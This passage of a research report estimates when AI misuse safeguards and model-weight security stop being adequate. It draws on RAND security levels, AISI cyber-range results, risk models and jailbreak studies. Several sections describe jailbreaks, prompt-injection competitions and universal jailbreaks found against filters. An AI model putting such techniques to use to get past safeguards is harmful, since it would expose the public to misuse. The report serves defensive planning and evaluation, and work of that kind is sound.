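A model that could automate AI research would be the most valuable one for a rival to steal, because the rival could use it to develop better models. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, argues that such a theft would eliminate America's lead and the time it gives American companies to make AI safe. Harjas concludes that these companies should not develop more capable models until they are secure against attacks by states. The argument is weaker for a rival with few chips, which would gain less because running thousands of automated researchers requires very large data centres. But that rival would still get a model that it might have taken years to build.

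### How an unchanged defence can drop a level

RAND's experts scored how feasible each type of attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A defence against an attack belongs to the lowest level at which attackers score above 1 for that attack. The scores describe what was feasible in 2024, and RAND warned that some might change substantially.

Suppose a company has every defence that level 3 requires, but none against one type of attack that only states can carry out. The table gives invented scores for that attack as AI hacking tools improve.

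| Situation | Amateurs | Opportunistic professionals | Criminal syndicates and insiders | States, routine | States, top priority | Company's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Syndicates get better AI tools | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| The tools become cheap | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The company's security level falls even though its staff, software and buildings stay the same. It starts at level 3 because criminals can't carry out the attack. Once they can, level 3 requires a defence the company lacks, so it falls to level 2. It falls to level 1 when opportunistic hackers can carry out the attack too.

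Eight of the 38 types of attack RAND identified were probably feasible only for states in 2024. A company that has prepared only for level 3 could drop to level 2 if criminals became able to carry out any one of the eight. RAND stresses that strong protection against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

AI tools probably spread some attacks faster than others. A language model can help a criminal group find software flaws, but it helps less with getting a spy hired or breaking into a guarded building. Weight security will therefore probably weaken first against attacks on software.

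The two pressures can also act together. Suppose a company's level 3 security is adequate because only criminals want to steal its model. If states routinely target its next model, the company will need level 4. If criminals' tools have also improved by then, its unchanged defences may provide only level 2.

### AI attacks on simulated company networks

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's weakly defended simulated network. CyberScoop reported that the model also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking challenges. No language model had solved any of them before April 2025.

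AISI then spent five months building a much harder range called Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped review its design. AISI had deliberately left a way into its earlier ranges, but not into this one. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

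AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and two news reports on it describe results that were far better than AISI had expected.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models.

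The median cost fell by 61% between two models that OpenAI released less than three months apart. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. A company that had tested a similar network against GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen the model fail every time and had little warning of what the next one could do. The samples are small, though. Twelve successes out of twelve are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78%.

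### What the results mean for an AI company

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) draws on AISI's technical report to describe several ways Zero Energy differed from a defended AI company. Some of these differences made the attack easier, while others may have made it harder.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Ordinary users of GPT-6.2 Astra would run into refusals and filters, so they could not simply pay $168 to attack a company. But those obstacles would not stop someone who had stolen the weights, or someone with an equally capable open-weight model, once one exists.

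The network had automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI agents responded to alarms. RAND's level 3 calls for continuous monitoring and for decoys that expose intruders. Current models may be weakest at evading detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evasion, up from 51%. If evasion has improved so little, a company that watches its network closely could catch an attacker that Zero Energy could not. However, this is one firm's test of one model, and a five-hour attack run overnight could finish before staff arrive in the morning.

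A setup error also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, so the test doesn't show that they could have got in entirely from outside. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation.

The models stopped after gaining control of the research systems. A thief who got that far would still have to find the weights and move terabytes of data out unnoticed.

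In other respects, a real company may be easier to break into. Zero Energy was small and had no cloud services, no old equipment and no employees to deceive. A leading AI developer has a large workforce, many suppliers and a public service that must stay online. AISI also notes that better agent software, a larger budget or a skilled person guiding the model could improve the results.

Zero Energy shows that a model without safeguards can compromise a well-designed but unmonitored network for less than the price of a cheap laptop. It doesn't show that the same model could steal the weights of a company that monitors its network and has several independent layers of security.

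According to Harjas, the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking control of two employees' accounts, with help from AI tools. An attacker with access to employee accounts would still be far from reaching the weights, at least if the company follows RAND's advice and puts further barriers between them. But the break-in is some evidence that a small team can get past the outer defences of a leading developer.

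### Where the leading developers stand

Level "2+" in Google's framework is meant to be stronger than RAND's level 2 but falls short of level 3. Anthropic's ASL-3 security is not interchangeable with RAND's level 3, because it does not have to withstand sophisticated insiders. RAND's level 3 covers insiders, whom RAND's experts generally considered a significant risk.

On 4 December, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below RAND's level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). A company at that level can keep out criminal syndicates but can't reliably stop skilled government hackers. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes the same story as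 placing both companies below level 3.

Whether security is at or below level 3 matters a great deal for criminals and insiders, since level 3 is the first level designed to stop them. A state could probably steal the weights either way. The evidence comes from anonymous sources describing reviews that outsiders can't check, but it fits RAND's view of how hard the higher levels are to reach.

If the report is right, weight security at both companies is already inadequate if the goal includes stopping state attackers. It may still be adequate against criminals, but with little or no margin. If AI tools enable criminals to carry out even one more type of attack, the companies could fall to level 2 unless they add a defence in time.

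### Do defenders gain as much from AI as attackers?

Defenders can use the same models, and often get them first, as the Project Glasswing partners did with Claude Mythos Preview. A developer has a greater advantage because it can test its own network with a new model before anyone outside has access. Running 1,000 simulated attacks at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy would cost $168,000, a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing.

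Models can find flaws that people miss. In an AISI test, one found, for under £150, a way for an ordinary user of a shared cloud system to reach other users' data. The attack took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

Software makers are also fixing flaws at a record pace. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws. Horne still expected many more incidents, because attackers can now find old weaknesses on a once unimaginable scale.

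Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. The attackers were using cheap open models, or access bought from illegal resellers, to exploit well-known weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC thought these tools gave the attackers no new abilities but made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Attackers who used to give up on a moderately protected company can now keep trying, which matches the middle of RAND's scale better than the top.

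Finding a flaw also helps a defender less than it helps an attacker, who can use it at once. The defender has to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing and install it everywhere. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An AI agent's mistake does the attacker little harm, but a mistake by an agent defending the network could shut down the business.

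AI companies are better placed than most to overcome this because they have the newest models, plenty of money and staff who know how to use both. A developer that attacks its own network with each new model and fixes what it finds could plausibly stay ahead of criminals who rely on software flaws, especially while open models lag several months behind.

That advantage is much smaller against states. A state can bribe an employee, tamper with equipment before delivery or listen for signals that leak from a building. Finding software flaws faster does little to prevent any of these. The defences include secure buildings, specially designed chips and thorough vetting, which is why the SL5 Task Force wants companies to start on them years before they need level 5.

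## How can the expiry level be estimated and turned into dates?

A developer estimates the expiry level by comparing the harm a safeguard lets through at each level of AI capability with the harm people are willing to tolerate. It then estimates the date by dividing the remaining distance to that level by the pace of progress. Some of the inputs are hard to measure, and published estimates of misuse risk often span a factor of ten or more.

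### An illustrative model

The model in this section is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. It takes the earlier formula for the risk that a guarded model adds and applies it to a year's worth of attackers. A safeguard is adequate while

*N* × *b* × (*u* − *f*) ≤ *T*

where

- *N* is the number of serious attempts a year,
- *b* is the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguard,
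- *u* is the chance that an attempt succeeds with the guarded model's full help,
- *f* is the chance that it succeeds with the best free help, and
- *T* is the tolerated number of added successful attacks a year.

The expiry level is the capability at which *u* = *f* + *T* / (*N* × *b*).

Suppose there are 10 serious attempts a year, 1 in 1,000 succeeds with free help, and people tolerate one added success per century, so *T* is 0.01 a year. If attackers get past the filter 5% of the time (*b* = 0.05), the filter expires when *u* reaches 0.021. If better attack tools raise *b* to 20%, it expires when *u* reaches 0.006.

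Expressing this as a capability level requires knowing how *u* grows with capability. Suppose *u* is 0.001 for a model that scores 100 on some capability index, and doubles with every 5 additional points. The table shows the added successful attacks per year.

| Capability index | *u* | Added attacks if *b* is 5% | Added attacks if *b* is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| 105 | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.002 |
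| 110 | 0.004 | 0.0015 | 0.006 |
| 115 | 0.008 | 0.0035 | 0.014 |
| 120 | 0.016 | 0.0075 | 0.030 |
| 125 | 0.032 | 0.0155 | 0.062 |

The limit of 0.01 falls at an index of about 122 with the original attack tools and about 113 with the better ones. The table converts these levels into dates, assuming that today's model scores 100 and the index rises by 10 to 20 points a year. The last two rows also assume a lead time of 9 months to build and deploy a replacement safeguard.

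| | Original attack tools | Better attack tools |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry level | 122 | 113 |
| Time left at 20 points a year | 1.1 years | 0.65 years |
| Time left at 10 points a year | 2.2 years | 1.3 years |
| Latest start on a replacement, at 20 points a year | In 4 months | A month ago |
| Latest start on a replacement, at 10 points a year | In 17 months | In 6 months |

In the right-hand column, the filter facing better attack tools would last 8 to 15 months, so a developer with a 9-month lead time may already be late. A single best guess of 15 points a year would hide this, because the filter would then last about 10 months and the developer would seem to have a month to spare. The early end of the range matters more than the middle because being late leaves the public exposed, while being early mostly costs money.

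Lead times vary widely. Anthropic released a Mythos-level model with new filters less than three months after finding that no safeguards were sufficient for one. The highest level of security for model weights requires facilities and chips that take years to build. So two safeguards with the same expiry level can require replacement work to begin at very different times.

The formula has a weakness when free models improve. If *f* rises to 0.021, the same as *u* at an index of 122, the left side of the formula is zero and the safeguard passes even if it stops nobody. But 10 attempts a year, each with a 2.1% chance of success, produce 0.21 successful attacks a year, or about one every five years. That is 21 times the tolerated number. A developer who uses this formula should therefore report the total risk alongside the added risk.

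Free models that follow some months behind have a milder effect. AISI put the lag on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months. With a 6-month lag and an index that rises 20 points a year, *f* is a quarter of *u*, and the expiry level rises only from 122 to about 124. At 10 points a year, *f* is half of *u*, and the level rises to about 127. The level rises in both cases because the guarded model adds less to a risk that is growing anyway.

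### From red-team effort to estimated risk

The most complete published method for estimating the left side of the formula is in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues at Redwood Research, MIT, AISI and the research programme MATS. In it, a hypothetical developer wants to show that an AI assistant with safeguards keeps expected harm below a stated limit. The example covers novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who have no chance of success unless they spend at least two weeks on an attempt.

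The developer first asks threat experts to write a set of harmful requests representing what a novice would need. Testers then try to get answers by any means a novice could use, including jailbreaks bought on the black market. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. This produces a curve for each tester, showing requests answered against hours spent.

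Banning the testers' accounts would keep interrupting this work, so the developer measures bans separately. It tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty to their score. The penalty is based on how long another team takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. Experts adjust the result for methods the team can't legally try, such as using stolen documents. The developer then combines the testers' curves and extends them to estimate the time needed for any number of requests.

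The next step converts time into risk. Experts estimate how many novices make an attempt each year, how long they persist, how much harm a success would cause, and how the chance of success grows with time spent. They make these estimates for two cases, one where novices have no help from the model and one where they have the unguarded model. The calculation treats safeguards as a delay. If a novice needs 30 days with the unguarded model to reach some chance of success, and getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice reaches that chance after 90 days.

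Suppose that 40% of novices would persist for 30 days but only 2% for 90 days (both figures are invented). Safeguards that add a 60-day delay would then reduce the number who persist long enough by a factor of 20. Ignoring free help, this corresponds to a *b* of 5% in the illustrative model. If a better jailbreaking tool cut the delay to 30 days, and 8% of novices would persist for the resulting 60 days, *b* would be 20%. More generally, *b* is the risk the AI model adds with its safeguards divided by the risk it would add without them.

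This makes *b* clearer in meaning than a jailbreak success rate, because *b* accounts for whether attackers give up before they get what they need.

The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the limit. Testing continues after release, because a much larger group of people can then search for jailbreaks and share them. If the estimate is rising toward the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

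To check whether a one-month response is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if someone suddenly published a universal jailbreak. In their example, risk increased quickly and eventually levelled off, and it exceeded the limit three months after the jailbreak appeared. A one-month response would be far too slow for attacks that take only days, such as some cyberattacks, and the method does not solve this problem.

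The month is enough only because the developer can restrict access as a last resort. Building a better filter may take longer. A developer willing to withdraw a model can therefore tolerate a longer lead time for the replacement filter, but legitimate users lose access in the meantime.

The example is a sketch, and its designers call the risk calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". The calculation assumes a fixed number of attempts a year, although a famous jailbreak might encourage more people to try. It also assumes that the testers are better than the novices and that the test requests cover the ways a novice could cause harm. Such coverage is harder to ensure when there are many routes to the same harm.

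The safety case estimates the risk from one model at one time. To estimate an expiry level, a developer would have to repeat the calculation for more capable models and find where the risk crosses the limit. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* likewise describes a safety case as something to revisit as capabilities and threats change.

### Where the inputs could come from

The chance of getting past a safeguard is the easiest input to measure repeatedly. Repeating the jailbreak test by Timm and colleagues on each new release would show how the cost of a universal jailbreak changes over time, but the results would combine the effects of changes in the model, the safeguards and the attacks.

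A developer could separate the effect of a more capable guarded model from the effect of better attack tools by running two experiments. In the first, it would put the same unchanged filter in front of successive models and measure whether the filter misses more attacks as the models improve. In the second, it would attack the original model and filter again with newer tools and measure whether the filter misses more than before. No published study appears to have done both.

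Uplift trials are the best evidence on *u* and *f*, but they usually cover only part of an attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack as a series of stages that must all succeed, and multiplies their chances of success. If three stages have chances of 50%, 10% and 20%, the whole attack has a 1% chance. A model that doubles the chance at one stage doubles the total, but a trial of that stage alone cannot show whether the total rose from 1% to 2% or from 0.01% to 0.02%. If an attacker can complete a stage by more than one route, the chance of completing it is higher than for any single route.

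In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people about the 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices, before and after its results were known. They asked respondents to estimate the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 for each of several possible results of a later trial.

The median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. The fivefold increase in laboratory success from 5% to 25% slightly more than doubled the forecast risk. One reason is that an attacker needs more than laboratory skill. Another is that the forecast included laboratory accidents, which do not depend on how well novices do. A developer who used the trial's success rate as *u* would probably set the expiry level too low.

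The same survey gives reason to be cautious about expert judgement. Before the results came out, the median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would succeed, but only 5% did. Virologists, who know the work best, predicted 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, predicted 16%, still about three times the actual rate. The respondents also expected AI to help, but novices with and without it did about equally well in the trial.

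This suggests asking skilled forecasters as well as specialists, and checking both groups' estimates against any result that can be measured. Expert judgement is still useful, since nobody can run a trial of a real attack. After the respondents had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of outbreak risk varied much less, though they did not necessarily become more accurate.

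Incident data should help most with *N*, but they have large gaps because attackers seldom publicise failed attacks and victims often don't disclose successful ones. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in cybercrime losses in 2024. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for worldwide damage, about 30 times as much. The two figures cover different places and costs, but a developer who counted only reported losses would still miss much of the harm.

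For rare catastrophes, incident data cannot confirm that a safeguard meets its objective. If no attack succeeded in 20 years, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15 a year, at 95% confidence, which is 15 times the limit in the illustrative model. Confirming a rate below 0.01 would take about 300 years without a successful attack, and both the models and the attackers would change in that time. Near misses, such as banned accounts, foiled plots and suspicious DNA orders, are more informative because they can at least show whether more people are trying. Anterola and colleagues hope that the incident reports required by the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 will improve such estimates.

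*T* is a choice about how much risk to accept, so more data will not settle it.

### What published risk models imply

Several quantitative models from 2025 and 2026 estimate how much harm an unguarded or widely available AI model would add. None calculates an expiry level, but the same arithmetic can show how effective a safeguard would have to be.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. The calculation starts with the number of people at different levels of training, then estimates how many could make a virus, how many would avoid being stopped, how many would try, how often an attack would spread, and how many people would die.

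Righetti considers future AI that could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning. AI would meet the threshold if a trial showed that it enabled an additional 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to synthesise influenza, and an expert panel found that it helped produce satisfactory attack plans. Without further safeguards, AI at this level would raise the number of people able to engineer a virus from about 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. Expected deaths would rise by about 12,000 a year.

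Suppose people tolerated an added risk of 0.1 percentage points a year, a figure that Righetti does not propose. Safeguards would then have to cut the added risk of 0.85 points to about 12% of what it would otherwise be. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work estimated a smaller rise, from 0.1% to 0.6%, so on their estimates cutting the added risk to 20% would be enough. But Righetti's 90% range for the risk with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%. Near the top of that range, *b* would have to be below 1%, so safeguards that are more than adequate on one plausible estimate would fall far short on another.

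Anterola and colleagues did a similar calculation for cyberattacks. For each of ten kinds of attack, they multiplied the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success. They then added up the results and subtracted the harm without AI. They estimated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to reduce effective access to about 1.5% of the ordinary public level.

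That 1.5% serves much the same purpose as *b*, and it covers identity checks, monitoring and stolen weights as well as jailbreaks. It is a target for auditors, since nobody has shown that any existing set of safeguards meets it. The target is also very uncertain. It relies on an estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the added harm scales with that estimate, so the target could be from about 7% to 0.7%. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the other inputs themselves.

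The model also leaves out any benefit to defenders. About 73% of the added harm comes from common attacks such as phishing, where defensive AI is probably most mature. If defensive AI cancelled three-quarters of the harm from these attacks, the total added harm would fall to $30.7 billion and the target would rise to about 3%. Unrestricted public access would still fail by a wide margin, while access for vetted users could pass or fail depending on the inputs.

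For biology, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too limited to set even a minimum threshold by this method, and they assigned no values to the number of attempts or the harm. Righetti estimated both from historical cases, comparisons with other crimes and expert judgement. The disagreement is partly about whether a very uncertain number is better than none. An estimate with a range that reflects its uncertainty at least shows which assumptions lead to which decision, but it should not be the only basis for releasing a model.

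*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to linking risk directly to capability. It models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing to espionage. For a given benchmark task, it estimates the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage if attackers had an AI that could complete the task. A simulation then draws thousands of combinations from these estimates to produce a distribution of annual harm.

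Someone with a stated limit on expected harm could look up the hardest benchmark task at which expected harm stays below that limit. That task would be an expiry level for the case without safeguards. But the capability scale is coarse, with only five tasks per benchmark, and Murray and colleagues warn against using their exact numbers for decisions.

Estimating the expiry level is difficult partly because expert judgement is hard to collect. One risk model, of ransomware attacks on small firms, required up to 50 estimates from each expert, in two rounds. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and 9 took part. For the other eight risk models, they used a language model playing five expert roles. They could compare the two methods on the ransomware model, where the human experts predicted much larger increases in risk than the language model did, in some cases more than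 ten times larger. An expiry level based on the language model's answers would therefore be much higher than one based on the experts' answers.

### Which input matters most

The table changes one assumption at a time in the illustrative model, starting from the case with the original attack tools.

| Change | Expiry level | Years left, at 20 and 10 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 122 | 1.1 to 2.2 |
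| Free help is twice as effective | 122 | 1.1 to 2.2 |
| Attackers get past the filter 20% of the time, not 5% | 113 | 0.65 to 1.3 |
| 100 attempts a year, not 10 | 108 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| 1 attempt a year | 138 | 1.9 to 3.8 |
| Attempts start at 10 a year and double every 10 points | 115 | 0.75 to 1.5 |
| *u* doubles every 2.5 points, not 5 | 111 | 0.55 to 1.1 |
| *u* doubles every 10 points | 144 | 2.2 to 4.4 |

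An error in the growth rate of *u* shifts the estimated expiry level more than the same proportional error in any other input. If *u* takes twice as many points to double, the distance to the expiry level doubles from 22 points to 44. Doubling *N* or *b*, or halving *T*, lowers the expiry level by only about 5 points. The effectiveness of free help has little effect while it is far below that of the guarded model, but a large effect once free models start to catch up.

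The likely error in each estimate matters too. A developer can test its own filter, so it might know *b* to within a factor of two or three, but it may not know *N* to within a factor of ten. In the study by Murray and colleagues, experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that a step in an attack succeeds. The developer should therefore research *N* or the growth of *u* next, even though *b* is easier to test.

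In their nine models, Murray and colleagues found that no single factor accounted for most of the uncertainty in total risk, and that the range of estimates generally widened as AI became more capable. The estimates are therefore least reliable for AI more capable than today's, which is where a working safeguard's expiry level lies.

Righetti's range for the annual risk with AI spans a factor of about 85, or 6.4 doublings. In the illustrative model, that much uncertainty would spread the expiry level over about 32 points, or 1.6 to 3.2 years of progress. An estimate with that spread is still useful for a safeguard with a lead time of a few months, but much less useful for one that takes several years to replace.

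### Separating errors in measurement from errors in pace

A date can be wrong because someone misjudged how capable today's models are or because AI progressed faster or slower than expected. AISI's work on cyberattacks shows how different the two errors are.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but this narrow range reflected how well the curve fitted past models and gave little indication of how later ones would perform. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

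If a safeguard expires after three more doublings, its expiry date depends on the estimated doubling time. The safeguard would last 24 months at the November estimate and 14 months at the February estimate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate from another research group, Lyptus Research, of 5.7 months per doubling since 2024. At that rate, the same safeguard would last 17 months.

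AISI's test set contained only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models completed nearly all of them, so the tests could no longer measure the limit of those models' abilities. The estimate also depends on the computing budget. The sevenfold rise in task length that AISI measured with a larger token budget is almost as large as the three doublings in this example, so a safeguard that seemed to have more than a year left could have almost none against an attacker who spends more on computing.

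Small samples add to the uncertainty. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated network attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anterola and colleagues calculate that its true success rate could be from about 3% to 56%.

A 4-point error in the illustrative model's index reading of 100 would move every date by 0.2 to 0.4 years, however far away the expiry level is. More testing reduces this error. The error from misjudging the pace grows with the distance to the expiry level. With 22 points to go, the difference between 10 and 20 points a year moves the date by more than a year, but with 5 points to go, it moves the date by three months.

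Expert forecasts mix the two as well. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 forecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect models to do that well on the test until after 2030, but models had already done so. Their estimate of how much the capability would raise the risk may still be sound, even though they were years off on the date.

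A developer could publish three ranges, for example an expiry level of 113 to 122, a current model level of 96 to 104, and progress of 10 to 20 points a year. These ranges imply that the safeguard will last between 5 months and 2.6 years. If the developer published only that final range, readers couldn't tell whether better tests could narrow it. With all three, a reader who expects faster progress can work out a new date without redoing the risk model.

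A developer can decide to start work on a replacement when capability reaches a set level, without an exact date. Haasnoot and colleagues recommend choosing "signposts", measurements that planners track to see whether a plan is still working, and setting in advance the values that call for action. At 20 points a year, the index would rise 15 points during a 9-month lead time. For an expiry level of 122, the developer would therefore start work when the index reached 107, or 103 to allow for a measurement error of 4 points. If progress then turned out to be only 10 points a year, a replacement begun at 107 would be ready nine months early. If better attack tools had lowered the expiry level to 113, the starting point would have been 98, which is below the index of today's model.

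## Can a safeguard that keeps being improved have an expiry level?

Unlike dikes, which stay roughly as built and face no attackers, AI safeguards have developers who keep repairing them and attackers who keep studying them for weak points. If a safeguard's strength depends mostly on how hard the two sides work, there may be no particular level of AI capability at which it stops being adequate.

A finding from AISI seems to support this objection. Among the AI models it compared, capability explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into them.

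### What the statistic measures

The data come from a competition that Gray Swan and AISI held in March and April 2025, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules in 44 simulated jobs, for example by showing a patient someone else's medical records. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded. Many used prompt injection, which means giving an agent instructions that conflict with its developer's or user's, often by hiding them in an email or web page that the agent reads.

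The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. AISI compared the attacks' average success rate on each model with its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

R² is the share of variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for. An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Davies describes the trend as slightly positive, with more capable models a little harder to attack. If the comparison covers all 19 models, the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, so capability could still have a moderate effect.

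Later evidence also suggests that how well safeguards work depends on the effort put into them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition with 13 newer models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were again only weakly linked to capability. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every weakness that FAR.AI found in July 2026 involved a known class of attack that already had a defence.

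Panfilov and colleagues appear to have found the opposite. In their tests, a curve based on capability predicted a model's vulnerability with an R² of 0.83, though they left four unusually robust Llama models out of the fit. But the models they tested ranged from a very small Llama model to OpenAI's o3, while AISI compared only leading models, which were much closer in capability. Both results can be right if capability matters across a wide range of models and effort matters more among models of similar capability.

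Neither result shows that capability is harmless. AISI's statistic measures how often attacks succeed, not how much harm a successful attack does. A more capable model can be jailbroken just as rarely as a weaker one and still be far more dangerous. The security company Penligent reports that AISI's universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 appeared to leave the model's performance on public hacking tests intact, which would give a successful attacker the model's full capabilities.

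The statistic also compares models that each had their own safeguards, whereas an expiry level concerns a single safeguard. If the developers of the most capable models also work hardest on safeguards, their effort could hide any weakening effect of greater capability.

### Counting upkeep as part of the safeguard

One reply to the objection is to state a safeguard's expiry level assuming a fixed rate of upkeep. The Dutch assessments already allow for this. In them, the national flood defence strategy, which includes upgrades, lasts longer than the Maeslant barrier alone.

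Some repairs to AI safeguards are fast. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over a session and impersonate the user. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. Other repairs are more extensive. Tests by AISI and CAISI led Anthropic to change the architecture of its filters.

The risk model from the previous section, in which there are 10 attempts a year and people tolerate one added success per century, can show how repair time affects the expiry level. Suppose attackers get past a filter 1% of the time while it is intact and 80% of the time while a universal jailbreak is in circulation, and that a new universal jailbreak appears, on average, 26 weeks after the developer fixes the last one. All of these numbers are invented.

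| Capability index | Highest tolerable chance of getting past the filter | Longest tolerable repair time |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 33% | 18 weeks |
| 115 | 14% | 5 weeks |
| 120 | 6.7% | 2 weeks |
| 125 | 3.2% | 5 days |
| 130 | 1.6% | 33 hours |
| 135 | 0.8% | None is short enough |

A safeguard has an expiry level of about 120 if its developer takes two weeks to fix a jailbreak, and about 125 if the developer takes five days. Above about 133, even instant repairs would not be enough, because the 1% of attackers who get past the intact filter already cause too much harm. Under these assumptions, a safeguard that its developer keeps repairing still has an expiry level. Only a filter with a failure rate below 1% would raise that upper limit.

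The weak point of this reply is the 26-week figure, which depends on the attackers as much as on the filter. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, some within hours, according to Penligent. OpenAI fixed those AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar methods. Criminals may need much longer than AISI's experts, but nobody has measured how long.

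A known attack is also easier to fix than a whole class of attacks. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found that the models' defences stopped nearly all attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's answers.

Average repair times can also mislead. The calculation assumes that attempts are spread evenly over the year, but attackers are more likely to try when they hear that a filter is broken. A five-day gap would be more than enough for a cyberattack that takes five hours, but it might be too short for a novice who needs weeks of laboratory advice, although the novice could save the answers. The repair also has to work, and AISI could not confirm that it did for GPT-5.5.

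### A curve of effort against capability

Another reply is to replace the single level with a band or a curve. The table above is a simple effort curve, showing how much faster a developer has to work as models become more capable. A developer could plot the staff, computing or repair speed needed to keep risk within the limit at each capability level. The safeguard would expire at the level where the developer could no longer provide what was needed.

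No one has published such a curve for a real safeguard. The closest work is by Panfilov and colleagues, who predicted jailbreak success from the capability gap between attacker and target. But their curve changed with the attack method. With the most effective of their four methods, jailbreaks remained feasible against targets further ahead of the attacker than with the other three.

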